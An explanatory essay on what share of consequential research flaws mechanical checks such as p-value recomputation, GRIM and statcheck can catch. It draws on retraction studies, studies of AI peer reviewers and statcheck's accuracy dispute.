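# How many serious research flaws can mechanical checks catch?

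## What counts as a serious flaw, and what can a mechanical check detect?

Readers can find some errors in scientific papers by redoing the arithmetic in a table or, if they have the data, rerunning the analysis. Other flaws, such as an unfair comparison or a questionnaire that measures the wrong thing, come to light only when someone who knows the subject thinks hard about the study or when someone runs a new one. Software now does much of the recalculation, and language models review whole papers, so how many serious errors a calculation can detect has become a practical question. The answer depends heavily on what "serious" and "detect" mean, and a hypothetical study helps to define both.

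Suppose a team gives a stress questionnaire, scored from 0 to 100, to 120 office workers, 60 of whom take a walk at lunch. The walkers average 47 and the non-walkers 52.45. The team runs a t-test, a standard test of whether two averages differ by more than chance would readily produce, and reports t(118) = 1.80, p = 0.03. Since p is below the usual threshold of 0.05, the team concludes that lunchtime walks lower stress.

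A flaw is *checkable from the paper* if the published text, tables and figures are enough to detect it. For example, if a paper reports a two-sided p-value below 0.05 for a t of 1.80 with 118 degrees of freedom, any reader with a statistics program can find that the correct value is 0.07.

The analysis script also contains an error. Three non-walkers skipped the questionnaire, and the data file marks a missing answer with the number 99. The script includes those 99s in the average as scores. The other 57 non-walkers average 50, so the real gap between the groups is 3 points, not 5.45. Nothing in the paper reveals the error, because the reported average of 52.45 for non-walkers is plausible. The error is *checkable with data and code*, meaning that detecting it requires the study's data, its code or both.

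The comparison between walkers and non-walkers is also flawed. Workers who control their own hours can get out at lunch more easily, and they may well be less stressed whether or not they walk. This is *confounding*, in which a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so produces or distorts the link between them. The team never asked about working hours, so neither the data file nor any table of results can settle the matter. Someone has to know enough about offices to suspect the problem, and then measure control over hours or assign walking at random. Such a flaw *needs judgement or new evidence*, since no procedure run on the paper, its data and its code will detect it.

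### Consequential flaws

Each of these is a *consequential flaw*, meaning that correcting it would change or remove support for a main conclusion of the paper. Many provable errors are not consequential. For example, a reader with the data could prove in seconds that the participants' average age was misprinted, but correcting it would not affect the conclusion. Arslan's *Bug Bounty Program* offers 10 euros for finding a coding error that changes a number in the supplement, 50 for one that changes a number in the manuscript but no conclusion, and 400 for one that changes the main conclusion in the abstract.

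Researchers define serious errors differently, which can change a count considerably. Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained an AI reviewer on submissions to a machine-learning conference. Their paper, *PaperCritic*, calls a criticism substantive if it raises a moderate to significant concern that a main claim or its central evidence may not hold, which is close to a consequential flaw. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to look for mistakes in published AI papers on points with a right or wrong answer. Their "substantive" also includes mistakes that would confuse a typical reader. One of their examples is a data set described as 30 million pairs when it holds about 0.3 million, an error that need not affect the paper's conclusions. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collects errors that led to an erratum or a retraction. Of its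 91 errors, 59 led to an erratum, which often leaves the conclusion unchanged.

People disagree about which flaws are serious even when the definition is fixed. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed 85.8 per cent of the time on whether it was correct, but only 59.9 per cent of the time on whether it was significant. Part of the gap arises because the scale had two grades for correctness and three for significance. Corrected for chance, agreement was still much higher on correctness (0.82) than on significance (0.44), where 1 is full agreement. So even when a calculation shows that a number is wrong, experts may disagree about whether the error matters.

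### Recalculation and opinion

A *mechanical check* is a fixed procedure whose result anyone can confirm by running it, without judging the subject matter. Examples include recomputing a p-value from its t statistic, adding up a column of percentages, and using a computer algebra program to test whether the two sides of an equation agree.

An AI reviewer's comment is an opinion, not a mechanical check, however good the reviewer is. If a language model reads the walking study and writes that the p-value looks too small, the reader has a suspicion to follow up. Once somebody recomputes the value and gets 0.07, the finding rests on the recalculation, regardless of who or what raised it. If the model writes that control over working hours may explain the result, there is nothing to recompute, so the comment remains an opinion, even though it may be the best one in the review.

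In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Their reviewer, Skepthical, tests numerical claims by running code and mathematical claims with computer algebra. On the astrophysics papers, it caught 80 per cent of the planted numerical errors, and GPT-5.5, given a one-sentence request for a referee report, caught the same share. Zubeldia and colleagues argue that these are different achievements, because anyone can inspect and rerun Skepthical's code, while GPT-5.5's verdict on a given equation is opaque and impossible to reproduce.

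That seems right, except that a language model still has to pick out the claims and translate them into code, and it can translate them badly. The procedure is mechanical only once the code is written, though anyone can inspect the code for a bad translation.

The claims that most need confirmation are those where a reviewer sounds most precise. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave the reviewers clean copies of the papers, 30 per cent of the mathematical errors that the leading systems flagged in astrophysics were false alarms, as were 67 per cent of those in machine learning. For general criticisms, the false alarm rate was 3 per cent. The difference may be partly due to how the claims were judged, since computer algebra can refute a claim about an equation outright, whereas a panel of language models judged the general criticisms.

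### Reproducibility, replicability and validity

Researchers already have terms for rechecking a study, but these do not match the three classes of flaw. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) gives the definitions used in SCORE, a large programme that rechecked findings in the social and behavioural sciences. *Reproducibility* means getting the reported result again from the same data and analysis. *Robustness* means getting a similar result from the same data with a different reasonable analysis. *Replicability* means getting a similar result on the same question from new data.

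In the walking study, rerunning the original script on the original data gives 5.45 points again, because the script still includes the 99s in the average. The result is reproducible, but the coding error remains. Catching it takes a further step, such as comparing the values being averaged with the file's codes for missing answers. A robustness test is only partly mechanical, because a computer can run a thousand alternative analyses but somebody has to decide which of them are reasonable. A replication at another firm, with the coding error fixed, might well find that walkers are less stressed, because control over hours would confound the comparison there too. The Center for Open Science warns that a successful reproduction does not by itself imply a successful replication. As this example illustrates, a successful replication does not establish that a study's design is sound either.

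For flaws of design the older vocabulary is more useful. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, distinguish four kinds of validity, by which they mean the approximate truth of an inference:

- *Statistical conclusion validity* concerns whether the supposed cause and the outcome really vary together, as walking and stress scores seem to.
- *Internal validity* concerns whether that link is causal, and this is where the confounder does its damage.
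- *Construct validity* concerns whether the things studied stand for the general ideas in the conclusion, for instance whether the questionnaire captures stress or only a bad mood.
- *External validity* concerns whether the causal link would hold for other people, settings, treatments and measures.

Both the wrong p-value and the coding slip damage statistical conclusion validity. Recalculation is most useful for checking this kind of validity, but it cannot determine whether a t-test suited the data. Shadish and colleagues write that assessing validity "always entails fallible human judgments". *Credibility Beyond Replicability*, a paper on reform in psychology, discusses the same four validities and argues that making findings more replicable would leave a wide range of the field's problems unsolved.

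### Two fractions that are easy to confuse

The *checkable share* is the fraction of consequential flaws that some mechanical check can detect. It is easily confused with the fraction of checkable errors that are consequential. Suppose a body of papers contains 100 consequential flaws, 20 of them checkable, and running every available check turns up 200 errors, including those 20. The checkable share is then 20%, while 10% of the checkable errors are consequential.

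| | Checks detect it | No check detects it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Not consequential | 180 | unknown | unknown |
| Total | 200 | unknown | unknown |

Checks detect 20 of the 100 consequential flaws, so the checkable share is 20 per cent. They detect 200 errors in all, so 10 per cent of detected errors are consequential. Multiplying that 10 per cent by the ratio of detected errors to consequential flaws gives the checkable share: 10 per cent × (200 ÷ 100) = 20 per cent. Someone who has only run checks knows the number of detected errors but not the number of consequential flaws, and so cannot calculate the checkable share. The two fractions can also change independently. If a better tool detected another 1,800 misprints, the 10 per cent would fall to 1 per cent, but the checkable share would still be 20 per cent.

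Most studies that run a checker over the literature measure the second quantity, if they measure either. Bianchi and colleagues reviewed 316 mistakes their GPT-5 checker had flagged in 60 papers. They confirmed 263 and judged 86 of those, about a third, potentially substantive. That share is surely too high for papers at large, because they picked papers in which the checker had already flagged at least one substantive mistake, and because their definition of "substantive" is loose. They also told the checker to ignore experimental design choices, so their result doesn't show how many consequential flaws a checker would miss.

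### What to divide by

The share caught also depends on whether we count flaws or papers. If the 100 consequential flaws are spread over 50 papers, two in each, and the 20 checkable flaws are all in different papers, checks will find a consequential flaw in 40 per cent of the papers. If the checkable flaws are instead in 10 papers, two in each, the share falls to 20 per cent. A headline about the 2,500 papers that Bianchi and colleagues scanned could use the 99.2 per cent in which the checker flagged at least one mistake, or the 24 to 36 per cent, depending on the venue, in which it flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake.

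Retractions are an imperfect denominator for the share of serious flaws that checks catch, even though somebody has already judged those flaws grave. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research (2026)* points out that a publisher's retraction record reflects its willingness and capacity to act as well as the amount of misconduct in its journals. The recorded reasons can also be too vague to classify. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs (2025)* starts from 6,018 papers listed as withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv for critical errors, but only 2,190 of the withdrawal comments clearly specify the error. Failed replications are an imperfect denominator too, because a replication can fail by chance or because the setting changed, even when the original study has no flaw.

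The way errors are selected for a collection can affect its proportions so much that they mean very little. Son and colleagues discarded any error that a reader could detect only with outside data or code, and kept only those that the original authors had admitted. They also reduced the number of duplicated images, which had dominated the set. Of the 91 errors left, 37 are faulty equations or proofs and two concern the set-up of an experiment. This doesn't show that bad experiments are rare, because an author can dispute a missing control more easily than a broken proof.

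Collections of planted errors don't depend on anyone admitting a mistake, but their designers choose how common each type of error is. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors, drawn evenly from a list of error types, in ten psychology papers, and says that nobody knows how errors are distributed in real papers.

### In principle and in practice

The checkable share is the proportion of flaws that a check could detect. People detect fewer, sometimes because materials such as data and code are missing, and sometimes because the paper reports too little. If the walking study had reported only "p < 0.05" and left out the t value, a reader would have needed the data to find the same mistake.

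Sometimes an AI agent has the tools to check a paper but doesn't use them. Zubeldia and colleagues gave the coding agent Claude Code the astrophysics papers twice, with the same model and software. With detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 scripts and caught 91 per cent of the planted numerical errors. It wrote no scripts when given a one-sentence request and caught only 42 per cent, although the errors were just as checkable.

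Omissions are even harder to detect. In one paper, Litvak deleted the disclosures about pre-registration (a public record of the analysis plan, made in advance) and the statement that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Anyone working through a checklist would notice the gap, but none of the AI systems reported it. All seven of the planted errors that every system missed were omissions of some sort.

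### Why the checkable share matters for AI critics

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. As *PaperSearchQA (2026)* describes the method, a separate verifier evaluates the model's final output, and training makes successful outputs more likely. If a developer trains a critic of research this way and rewards it only for flaws that a mechanical check confirms, then on the walking study the critic is rewarded for flagging the p-value, and for flagging the 99s if it has the files. It gets no reward for a remark about control over working hours, whether the remark is shrewd or silly, so training gives it no signal for telling the two apart. If unconfirmed remarks are penalised, the critic will learn to leave them out. This gap would be tolerable if mechanical checks could confirm 90 per cent of serious flaws, but if they could confirm only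 20 per cent, the reward would miss four-fifths of them. Skill at recalculation might carry over to questions of design, but the reward would not show the developer whether it had.

A language model can judge the criticism instead of a mechanical check. *ProReviewer (2026)* uses rules to reward features such as completeness, and a language model to judge the quality of a review's content. Ryu and colleagues rely on judge models throughout. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough (2026)* reports that training in which a judge marks answers against a rubric is robust to erroneous rewards. Ryu and colleagues found less room for error in reviewing papers. When they used a weaker model to judge whether criticisms rested on correct premises, the share of their critic's points that were both sound and substantive fell by 27 percentage points. Human judges would not remove the difficulty either, because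 pairs of experts in the same study correlated at only about 0.6 on which criticisms were sound and substantive.

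## What do retraction notices say went wrong?

When a journal retracts a paper, it usually publishes a notice explaining why. Researchers have sorted thousands of these notices, which makes them an obvious but imperfect place to start counting serious flaws. Many retractions have little to do with a wrong conclusion, and the people who write the notices often have reasons to be vague.

Researchers disagree about whether error or misconduct accounts for more retractions. In *Retractions in the research literature*, Nath, Marcus and Druss (2006) attributed 61.8 per cent of the retractions they found for 1982 to 2002 to unintentional error, which included mistakes in sampling, procedures and data analysis. In *Misconduct accounts for the majority of retracted scientific publications*, Fang, Steen and Casadevall (2012) reviewed all 2,047 retracted papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical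 research, and attributed 21.3 per cent to error and 67.4 per cent to misconduct. The misconduct share consisted of fraud or suspected fraud (43.4 per cent of all the retracted papers), duplicate publication, which means publishing the same work twice (14.2 per cent), and plagiarism (9.8 per cent).

The two teams covered different years and used different evidence. Besides the notices, Fang and colleagues read news reports and findings from the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct allegations in federally funded research. These sources led them to change the cause they assigned to 158 retractions. The notice for one paper cited "flaws in methodological execution and data analysis", but a Harvard investigation found many instances of fabricated and falsified data in the paper. Someone who read only the notice would have classified the problem as an analysis error, perhaps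 one that recalculation could have caught.

Grieneisen and Zhang (2012), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Retracted Articles from the Scholarly Literature*, did rely on the notices, covering 4,232 retracted publications in all fields. Excluding the 14 per cent with no stated reason, only 20 per cent involved allegations of research misconduct, 42 per cent involved questionable data or interpretations, and 47 per cent involved publishing misconduct, mainly plagiarism and duplicate publication. These categories overlap because some notices gave several reasons. According to The Scientist's *Do innocent errors cause most retractions*, Fang called this reliance on notices a "methodological weakness", and the Harvard case suggests he was right.

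### Paper mills and mass retractions

Recent counts often attribute an even smaller share of retractions to error. *Retractions in Rheumatology* (2026) attributes 75.3 per cent of 381 retractions to misconduct and 14.9 per cent to data errors without misconduct. *Characteristics of retracted biomedical research papers from Latin American institutions* (2025) gives corresponding shares of 63.0 and 21.5 per cent for 181 papers, close to the figures Fang and colleagues reported.

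A single publisher can change such figures considerably, as happened in nursing. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* (2025), which uses the database kept by the blog Retraction Watch, attributes 87.3 per cent of retractions to misconduct and 6.1 per cent to honest error. But journals retracted 254 nursing papers in 2023, 247 of them for compromised peer review, because the publisher Hindawi was retracting papers en masse. Without the Hindawi papers, the misconduct share falls to 66.9 per cent.

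Some manuscripts that get through compromised review come from *paper mills*, organisations that sell fraudulent research. *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* (2026) names compromised peer review as the most common reason for retracting papers on AI, and argues that paper mills and fake-review rings, long familiar in biomedicine, are now reaching AI research.

Retractions for compromised peer review are hard to use for estimating the share of serious flaws that mechanical checks can catch. Readers can learn from the notice how the paper got into the journal, but they may not be able to tell whether the study was invented, sloppy or sound. Counting every such paper as seriously flawed would mean guessing, so it seems better to leave these papers out unless someone has established what was wrong with the research itself.

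### Misconduct that a machine can find

Copied text is the easiest kind of misconduct to detect by machine, because a program can compare a manuscript with everything already published. According to Science News' *Misconduct prompts most retractions*, retractions for plagiarism and duplicate publication began to appear in 2005, as publishers adopted software to detect both. But copying is seldom a consequential flaw, because a plagiarised result may still be correct. A plagiarism checker can therefore detect copying reliably without increasing the share of serious flaws that mechanical checks can catch.

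Duplicated images matter more, because if the same photograph stands for two different experiments, at least one of them lacks the evidence that the authors claim for it. A program can flag the match from the published figures, but a person still has to rule out innocent explanations, such as two experiments that shared a control. *Correcting the literature* classifies 26 per cent of 123 retractions as fraud, but only 9 per cent when image manipulation is excluded, so roughly two-thirds of the fraud in that sample involved images.

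Invented numbers may leave no trace, because someone who makes up a whole data file can run a real t-test on it, and all the numbers in the paper will then be consistent. Selective reporting is just as hard to see. Fang and colleagues describe a *Journal of Cell Biology* paper whose authors retracted it because follow-up experiments had contradicted a figure showing that a protein was absent. The Office of Research Integrity later found that the first author had chosen a particular blot, an image of protein bands, to show the desired result. A search for duplicated images would not detect that, because the evidence was in the blots the author left out.

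The retraction record probably overstates the share of fraud that leaves traces, since fraud without traces is less likely to be discovered. The record may also become outdated quickly. Casadevall, one of Fang's co-authors, told Science News, "The better the filter, the better the fraud," meaning that people get better at hiding fraud as checks improve.

### Notices about data and analysis

The most useful study here is *The Epidemiology of Errors in Data Capture, Management, and Analysis* (Baldridge, Bellinger and colleagues, 2024), which excludes most misconduct. The researchers started with 21,252 records in the Retraction Watch database. They kept papers published since 2011 in medical and related subjects whose reason codes pointed to problems such as errors in data or analysis, then removed any with a code for gross misconduct, such as fabrication, which left 1,266. After reading the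 abstracts, they kept the 884 that reported clinical research or laboratory work with a direct bearing on human disease.

Two reviewers read each notice and decided whether it described a problem in generating or acquiring data, in preparing or analysing data, in both, or in neither.

| Problem described in the notice | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Generating or acquiring data only | 336 | 38% |
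| Preparing or analysing data only | 217 | 25% |
| Both | 31 | 4% |
| Something else, or too vague to place | 294 | 33% |
| No usable information | 6 | 1% |

Counting the 31 notices in both categories gives the headline figures of 42 per cent for acquisition and 28 per cent for analysis. Of the 294 notices that fitted neither category, some concerned the design or conduct of the study, some concerned a duplicated figure, and some gave no more detail than "serious scientific errors".

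The reviewers disagreed on 281 of the 884 notices, almost a third, and settled those by discussion. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.50 on whether a notice described a problem in acquiring data and 0.67 on whether it described one in analysis. Half the notices were 109 words or shorter, so the reviewers had little information to go on. The filter also may not have removed all the misconduct. Baldridge and colleagues suspected that "lost" data might sometimes be a cover for a fabricated figure, and that "serious statistical errors" might sometimes mean somebody had manipulated a model to get the desired p-value.

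### Why 28 per cent is not the checkable share

A recalculation would miss some of the errors in the 28 per cent and catch some of the others.

Baldridge and colleagues print 15 extracts from notices about preparing or analysing data. By a rough sorting, eight describe mistakes in handling the data, such as a faulty merge of two files, and six describe a poor choice of method or comparison. The remaining one mentions only "statistical errors". Baldridge and colleagues chose the extracts as illustrations, so the proportions give only a hint of the category's makeup, but it plainly includes many flaws that no fixed procedure would flag.

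One of the six involves *immortal time bias*, which arises when people have to survive for some time to be counted in a group. Suppose researchers compare heart patients who completed a year of rehabilitation with patients who did not. Everyone in the first group survived the year, so rehabilitation will appear to prolong life even if it does nothing. Rerunning the code will reproduce the misleading survival figures. To catch the error, a reader has to consider when follow-up began for each patient. A program could compare the dates, but someone would first have to realise that the dates were the problem.

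These slips can be checked, but often only with the original files. In a *JAMA* trial of a support programme for hospital patients with chronic lung disease, the team accidentally reversed the two treatment groups when it converted their codes from 1 and 2 to 0 and 1. The published figures could still have agreed with one another, because swapping two labels doesn't change the size of a difference or its p-value. Rerunning the analysis on the recoded file would have given the published answer too. A checker would have needed the recoding step or the original list of assignments to find the mistake.

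Another team accidentally ran its anonymisation code twice. The first run gave matching identifiers to patients' biological samples and their clinical records, and passed quality control. The second replaced these with random identifiers, so the samples were no longer linked to the right patients, although a dataset with this error can look normal.

Some problems in acquiring data are checkable. For example, a program can quickly find duplicated records in a data file. Other mistakes are visible only by comparing the file with the original forms. One team had entered some positive results as negative, and another had loaded the answers from a different questionnaire into its statistics software. Both mistakes count as checkable if "the study's data" includes the forms. It seems reasonable to include them where they survive, though few outsiders will ever see them.

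Misidentified cells are a more awkward case because detecting them *needs new evidence*, even though it needs very little judgement. A laboratory can test whether a cell line matches its label, and the result may be as firm as any recalculation. But the test requires a sample of the cells and can't be done from the paper, data or code.

Outsiders could have checked few of these papers. Of the 786 that Baldridge and colleagues could read in full, 9 per cent used publicly available data and 3 per cent offered data on request. The other 89 per cent had no statement about data availability (the figures add to 101 because of rounding).

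### Other counts of honest errors

Casadevall, Steen and Fang took the retractions in PubMed for which they had found no misconduct, 423 of them, and sorted them by cause. Retraction Watch's *Barriers to retraction may impede correction of the literature* (2014) reproduces their main results. The most common causes were laboratory errors, analytical errors and results that nobody could reproduce. The mix had changed over time:

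| Cause | Before 2000 | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 27% | 11.5% |
| Unexplained failure to reproduce the result | 23.3% | 11.5% |
| Analytical error | 12.2% | 23.1% |

Casadevall and colleagues suggest that studies producing large amounts of numerical data offer more opportunities to mishandle it. If so, the checkable share may be growing, at least in biomedicine. Their later figure of 23.1 per cent is not far from the 28 per cent that Baldridge and colleagues found, although the two teams selected and categorised their papers differently, and neither team separated slips from bad choices of method.

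The researchers who made the errors can give more detail than the notices do. For *Opening the black box of article retractions* (2024), Kovacs, Varga and colleagues wrote to the researchers behind 5,041 retracted papers that Retraction Watch had tagged with errors in data management. Of the 217 who answered the opening question, 120 said such errors had not caused their retraction. They may have been defending themselves, or the tags may have been wrong, so a count based on tags alone is unreliable.

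The remaining 97 completed the survey, and 85 of them described an error that the team could classify. Incorrect processing or analysis accounted for 16 errors, miscoded data for 12, data entry for nine, and lost data, documentation or materials for another nine. The rest fell into 14 other types. Processing, coding and entry errors together make up 37 of the 85, or 44 per cent, and someone with the files could presumably have found many of them. That percentage covers only errors in data management, not contaminated samples or bad designs. Fewer than 5 per cent of the people contacted responded, and those willing to discuss a retraction may have been the ones whose mistakes were more innocent.

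The most common cause they gave was inattention. This fits the switched labels and the code run twice, mistakes that people who understand statistics can still make and that would have been easy to fix before publication.

### What journals leave unretracted

All these studies count only errors that somebody discovered and a journal acted on. Retractions for plagiarism appeared suddenly after 2005, which shows how much that record can depend on the tools available to detect problems. If journals mostly retract what they can prove, errors with a clear right answer will be over-represented, and retraction data will overstate the share of errors that mechanical checks can catch.

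Some direct evidence shows that journals do not retract every paper known to be wrong. Casadevall and colleagues found few retractions for contaminated cell lines, although biologists know that the problem has affected numerous papers. They also cite a 1993 report in *Nature* that a combination of drugs halted the replication of HIV. The report turned out to be wrong, but the journal issued a correction instead of a retraction. Other researchers had also disproved a widely publicised paper's claim that a bacterium built arsenic into its DNA, but the paper had not been retracted when Casadevall and colleagues wrote.

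The evidence on design flaws is more indirect. Retraction Watch classifies retractions using more than a hundred reason codes, including narrow ones for unpaid fees and for accepted conference papers that nobody presented. No code is specific to confounding, an invalid measure or an overstated conclusion. The nearest are "Error in Methods", for mistakes in choosing or carrying out an experimental protocol, and "Bias Issues or Lack of Balance", which covers any dispute about bias in any part of a paper. The codes are based on the contents of notices, so the lack of specific codes suggests that journals rarely give these reasons, though such cases could be recorded under a broader code. A confounded comparison usually leads to an argument, and the authors can defend it for years. If weak designs are common, which is a separate question, most of them will not lead to a retraction.

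The list also groups errors that mechanical checks could catch with errors they could not. "Error in Analyses" covers mistakes in evaluating data as well as mistakes in calculation, so a misplaced decimal point and an unsuitable statistical model receive the same code. Even a complete database would therefore not show what share of the errors could be caught mechanically.

Retraction notices can also undercount errors that are easy to confirm. A coding slip, for example, can go unnoticed for decades if nobody outside the team has the files. In the notices that Baldridge and colleagues read, authors had started the process in 40 per cent of cases and readers in 6 per cent, so retraction often depends on authors finding and reporting their own mistakes. Nearly half of the researchers surveyed by Kovacs and colleagues said that retraction had caused them extreme stress. The changes respondents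 made afterwards included keeping better backups, double-checking code and resolving never to admit errors publicly.

Daniele Fanelli, who studies research misconduct, told Retraction Watch that retractions for error are a less biased guide than retractions for misconduct, because authors initiate them. But he thought, probably rightly, that the figures still showed more about the fields and countries where authors had begun to retract their mistakes than about errors in general.

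Retraction notices can also be vague. In *Retractions of publications in radiomics* (2025), a study of retracted papers on extracting data from medical scans, 11 of 20 notices used a standard text that left it unclear whether anyone had committed misconduct. By contrast, *Correcting the literature* reports a clear reason for 122 of its 123 retractions. But even a reason that separates fraud from a mistake may not show whether a calculation would have caught the mistake.

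### The share with and without misconduct

These sources cannot provide a precise checkable share, but they do allow rough limits.

Casadevall and colleagues attributed 23.1 per cent of retractions for honest error since 2000 to analytical error. If about half of these were slips, as the extracts from Baldridge and colleagues weakly suggest, a cautious estimate is that checks could detect about 12 per cent of honest errors. A generous estimate counts every problem in preparing or analysing data as checkable, which gives 248 of the 584 notices that Baldridge and colleagues could classify, or 42 per cent. This includes bad choices of method that no check would catch, and it leaves notices about design out of the total. The true figure for retracted errors is therefore probably lower, unless comparison with the original records would reveal a great many acquisition errors.

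Including fraud requires a guess about how much of it software can detect. The cautious guess is none, and the generous one is about 65 per cent, which assumes that software could find every manipulated image in the fraud cases from *Correcting the literature*, and nothing else. The second row below uses the proportions from Fang and colleagues, who found about two frauds for every error. The third row adds plagiarism and duplicate publication, and assumes that software finds all of both.

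| Retractions counted | Cautious | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| Honest errors only | 12% | 42% |
| Errors and fraud | 4% | 58% |
| All retractions, including copied work | 26% | 61% |

The third row is in the table because a headline about "retracted papers" would probably use its figure, which on the cautious assumptions is more than six times the one above it. It is not really a checkable share, because copied work may have no consequential flaw.

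Including fraud greatly widens the range and changes which checks are useful. A program can find duplicated images in the published paper, but most of the honest mistakes described in the notices can be found only with the data, the code or the original records. Someone with only the paper might therefore catch a fair number of frauds but very few honest mistakes.

The errors-only row is the better guide for a critic meant to find mistakes in good-faith research. But it leaves out confounded studies that journals never retract, which would lower the share if counted, and coding errors that nobody has found, which would raise it. Retraction records can't show which effect is larger.

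## How often do published numbers contradict each other, and does it matter?

A program that runs the same check on every paper in a journal can find errors that nobody has reported, which don't appear in retraction records. Two well-known checks, one for p-values and one for averages, need only the published paper.

### Recomputing a p-value

As in the walking study, a reader can recompute a p-value from the t statistic and its degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size. If the reported result is t(28) = 1.90, p = .03, the recomputed p-value is about .07. Because .03 and .07 fall on opposite sides of the .05 threshold, this mismatch is a *decision inconsistency*. If both values were on the same side, it would be an ordinary inconsistency.

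Sacha Epskamp and Michèle Nuijten wrote a free program, statcheck, that does this for whole folders of papers. It converts each article to plain text and searches for results in American Psychological Association (APA) format, then recomputes each p-value and compares it with the printed one (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015, *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*).

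Statcheck allows for rounding. A reported t of 2.0 could be rounded from anything between 1.95 and 2.05. With 28 degrees of freedom, that range gives p-values from .0613 down to .0498, so statcheck accepts "p < .05" even though a t of exactly 2.0 gives p = .055.

Statcheck also allows for one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. If "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional" appears anywhere in the article, statcheck accepts any p-value that would be correct for a one-sided test. This can make it miss a real error. The one-sided p-value for t(28) = 1.90 is .034, so p = .03 would pass in any paper that used the word "directional", even if the authors had run a two-sided test.

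### Testing whether an average is possible

The GRIM test, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", applies to averages of whole numbers. Suppose 28 people each give a whole-number rating and the paper reports a mean of 3.48. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but a total of 97 gives a mean of 3.46 and a total of 98 gives 3.50. The mean, the sample size or the description of the ratings must therefore be wrong.

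GRIM catches fewer errors as samples grow. With 28 people, only 28 of every 100 two-decimal means are possible, so the test would catch about 72 per cent of random misprints. With 80 people it would catch 20 per cent, and with 100 or more it would catch none unless the paper reported a third decimal. Averaging several questions per person has the same effect. If each person's score is the mean of four ratings, 28 people supply 112 whole numbers, and a mean of 3.48, impossible with one rating each, becomes possible.

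A related test, GRIMMER, extends the reasoning to standard deviations, which measure how spread out the scores are. Another, TIDES, checks standard deviations against the ends of the scale. For example, ratings from 1 to 5 that average 1.2 cannot have a standard deviation of 1.5, because the largest possible value, reached if everyone answered either 1 or 5, is about 0.9.

Brown and Heathers, who devised GRIM, found at least one impossible mean in about half of 71 papers, according to *Statistical Errors in Primary Studies*, a Springer Nature Communities post by researchers who tried both checks. These researchers found GRIM hard to automate because someone has to confirm that the scores are whole numbers and work out how many people each average covers. In a bachelor's thesis, Pleunes used an AI script to attempt this, but it missed many errors because the numbers it needed were scattered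 through the text.

### Prevalence in psychology and linguistics

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on articles from eight psychology journals. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental linguistics* (Etemady and Roettger, 2025) reports the same check for 13 journals that publish experiments on language.

| | Psychology, 1985–2013 | Linguistics, 2000–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles scanned | 30,717 | 13,065 |
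| Articles with results statcheck could read | 16,695 | 6,268 |
| p-values recomputed | 258,105 | 82,991 |
| p-values that were inconsistent | 9.7% | 12.6% |
| p-values with a decision inconsistency | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Readable articles with any inconsistency | 49.6% | 49% |
| Readable articles with a decision inconsistency | 12.9% | 12% |

The last two rows leave out articles in which statcheck found nothing to check. Statcheck found decision inconsistencies in 7 per cent of all the psychology articles.

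The rates per article also depend on how many tests an article reports. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had the highest share of articles with an inconsistency, 57.6 per cent, but one of the lowest rates per p-value, 9.0 per cent, because its articles contain so many tests. This may be one reason why earlier studies disagree so widely. Nuijten and colleagues list seven, and those that gave a figure found decision inconsistencies in 2.6 to 20.5 per cent of articles.

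The errors tend to make results look significant. In the psychology articles, 1.56 per cent of the p-values reported as significant were decision inconsistencies, compared with 0.97 per cent of those reported as non-significant. Authors may round p-values down on purpose, or check less carefully when they get the results they hoped for. Journals may also be more willing to publish a paper whose mistake made the result look significant. Recalculation lowers the share of significant results from 76.6 to 74.4 per cent, so the overall effect on the literature is small.

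### The dispute over statcheck's accuracy

In 2016, the researchers behind statcheck posted automatic reports on thousands of papers to PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. Two of the reports covered papers by the psychologist Thomas Schmidt, who checked the flagged results by hand in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016). He found that 4 of the 18 flagged results in one paper were real mistakes, and 1 of the 17 in the other.

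Most of the false alarms in the first paper came from a statistical correction. When researchers measure the same people several times, a standard F-test can give p-values that are too small, so they adjust the p-value upwards. By custom, many papers print the adjusted p-value next to the original degrees of freedom, and statcheck then reports a mismatch. If the researchers had skipped the correction, the numbers would have matched, so a paper can pass statcheck despite a mistake in its analysis.

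The two sides disagreed about how common such corrections are. Nuijten and colleagues had found the word "Bonferroni", the name of a common correction for running many tests, in only 0.3 per cent of their articles. Schmidt found it in 7.6 per cent of about 800 papers on his own computer, which were not a random sample. Statcheck's developers accepted in their reply, *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), that corrections were more common than they had estimated, but found that they did not explain the high rate of inconsistencies.

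The reply also reports that statcheck catches 85.3 to 100 per cent of true inconsistencies, depending on the settings, and classifies 96.2 to 99.9 per cent of results correctly. Schmidt recalculated from the same data and concluded that statcheck catches only 52 per cent of true inconsistencies and that 40 per cent of its flags are wrong.

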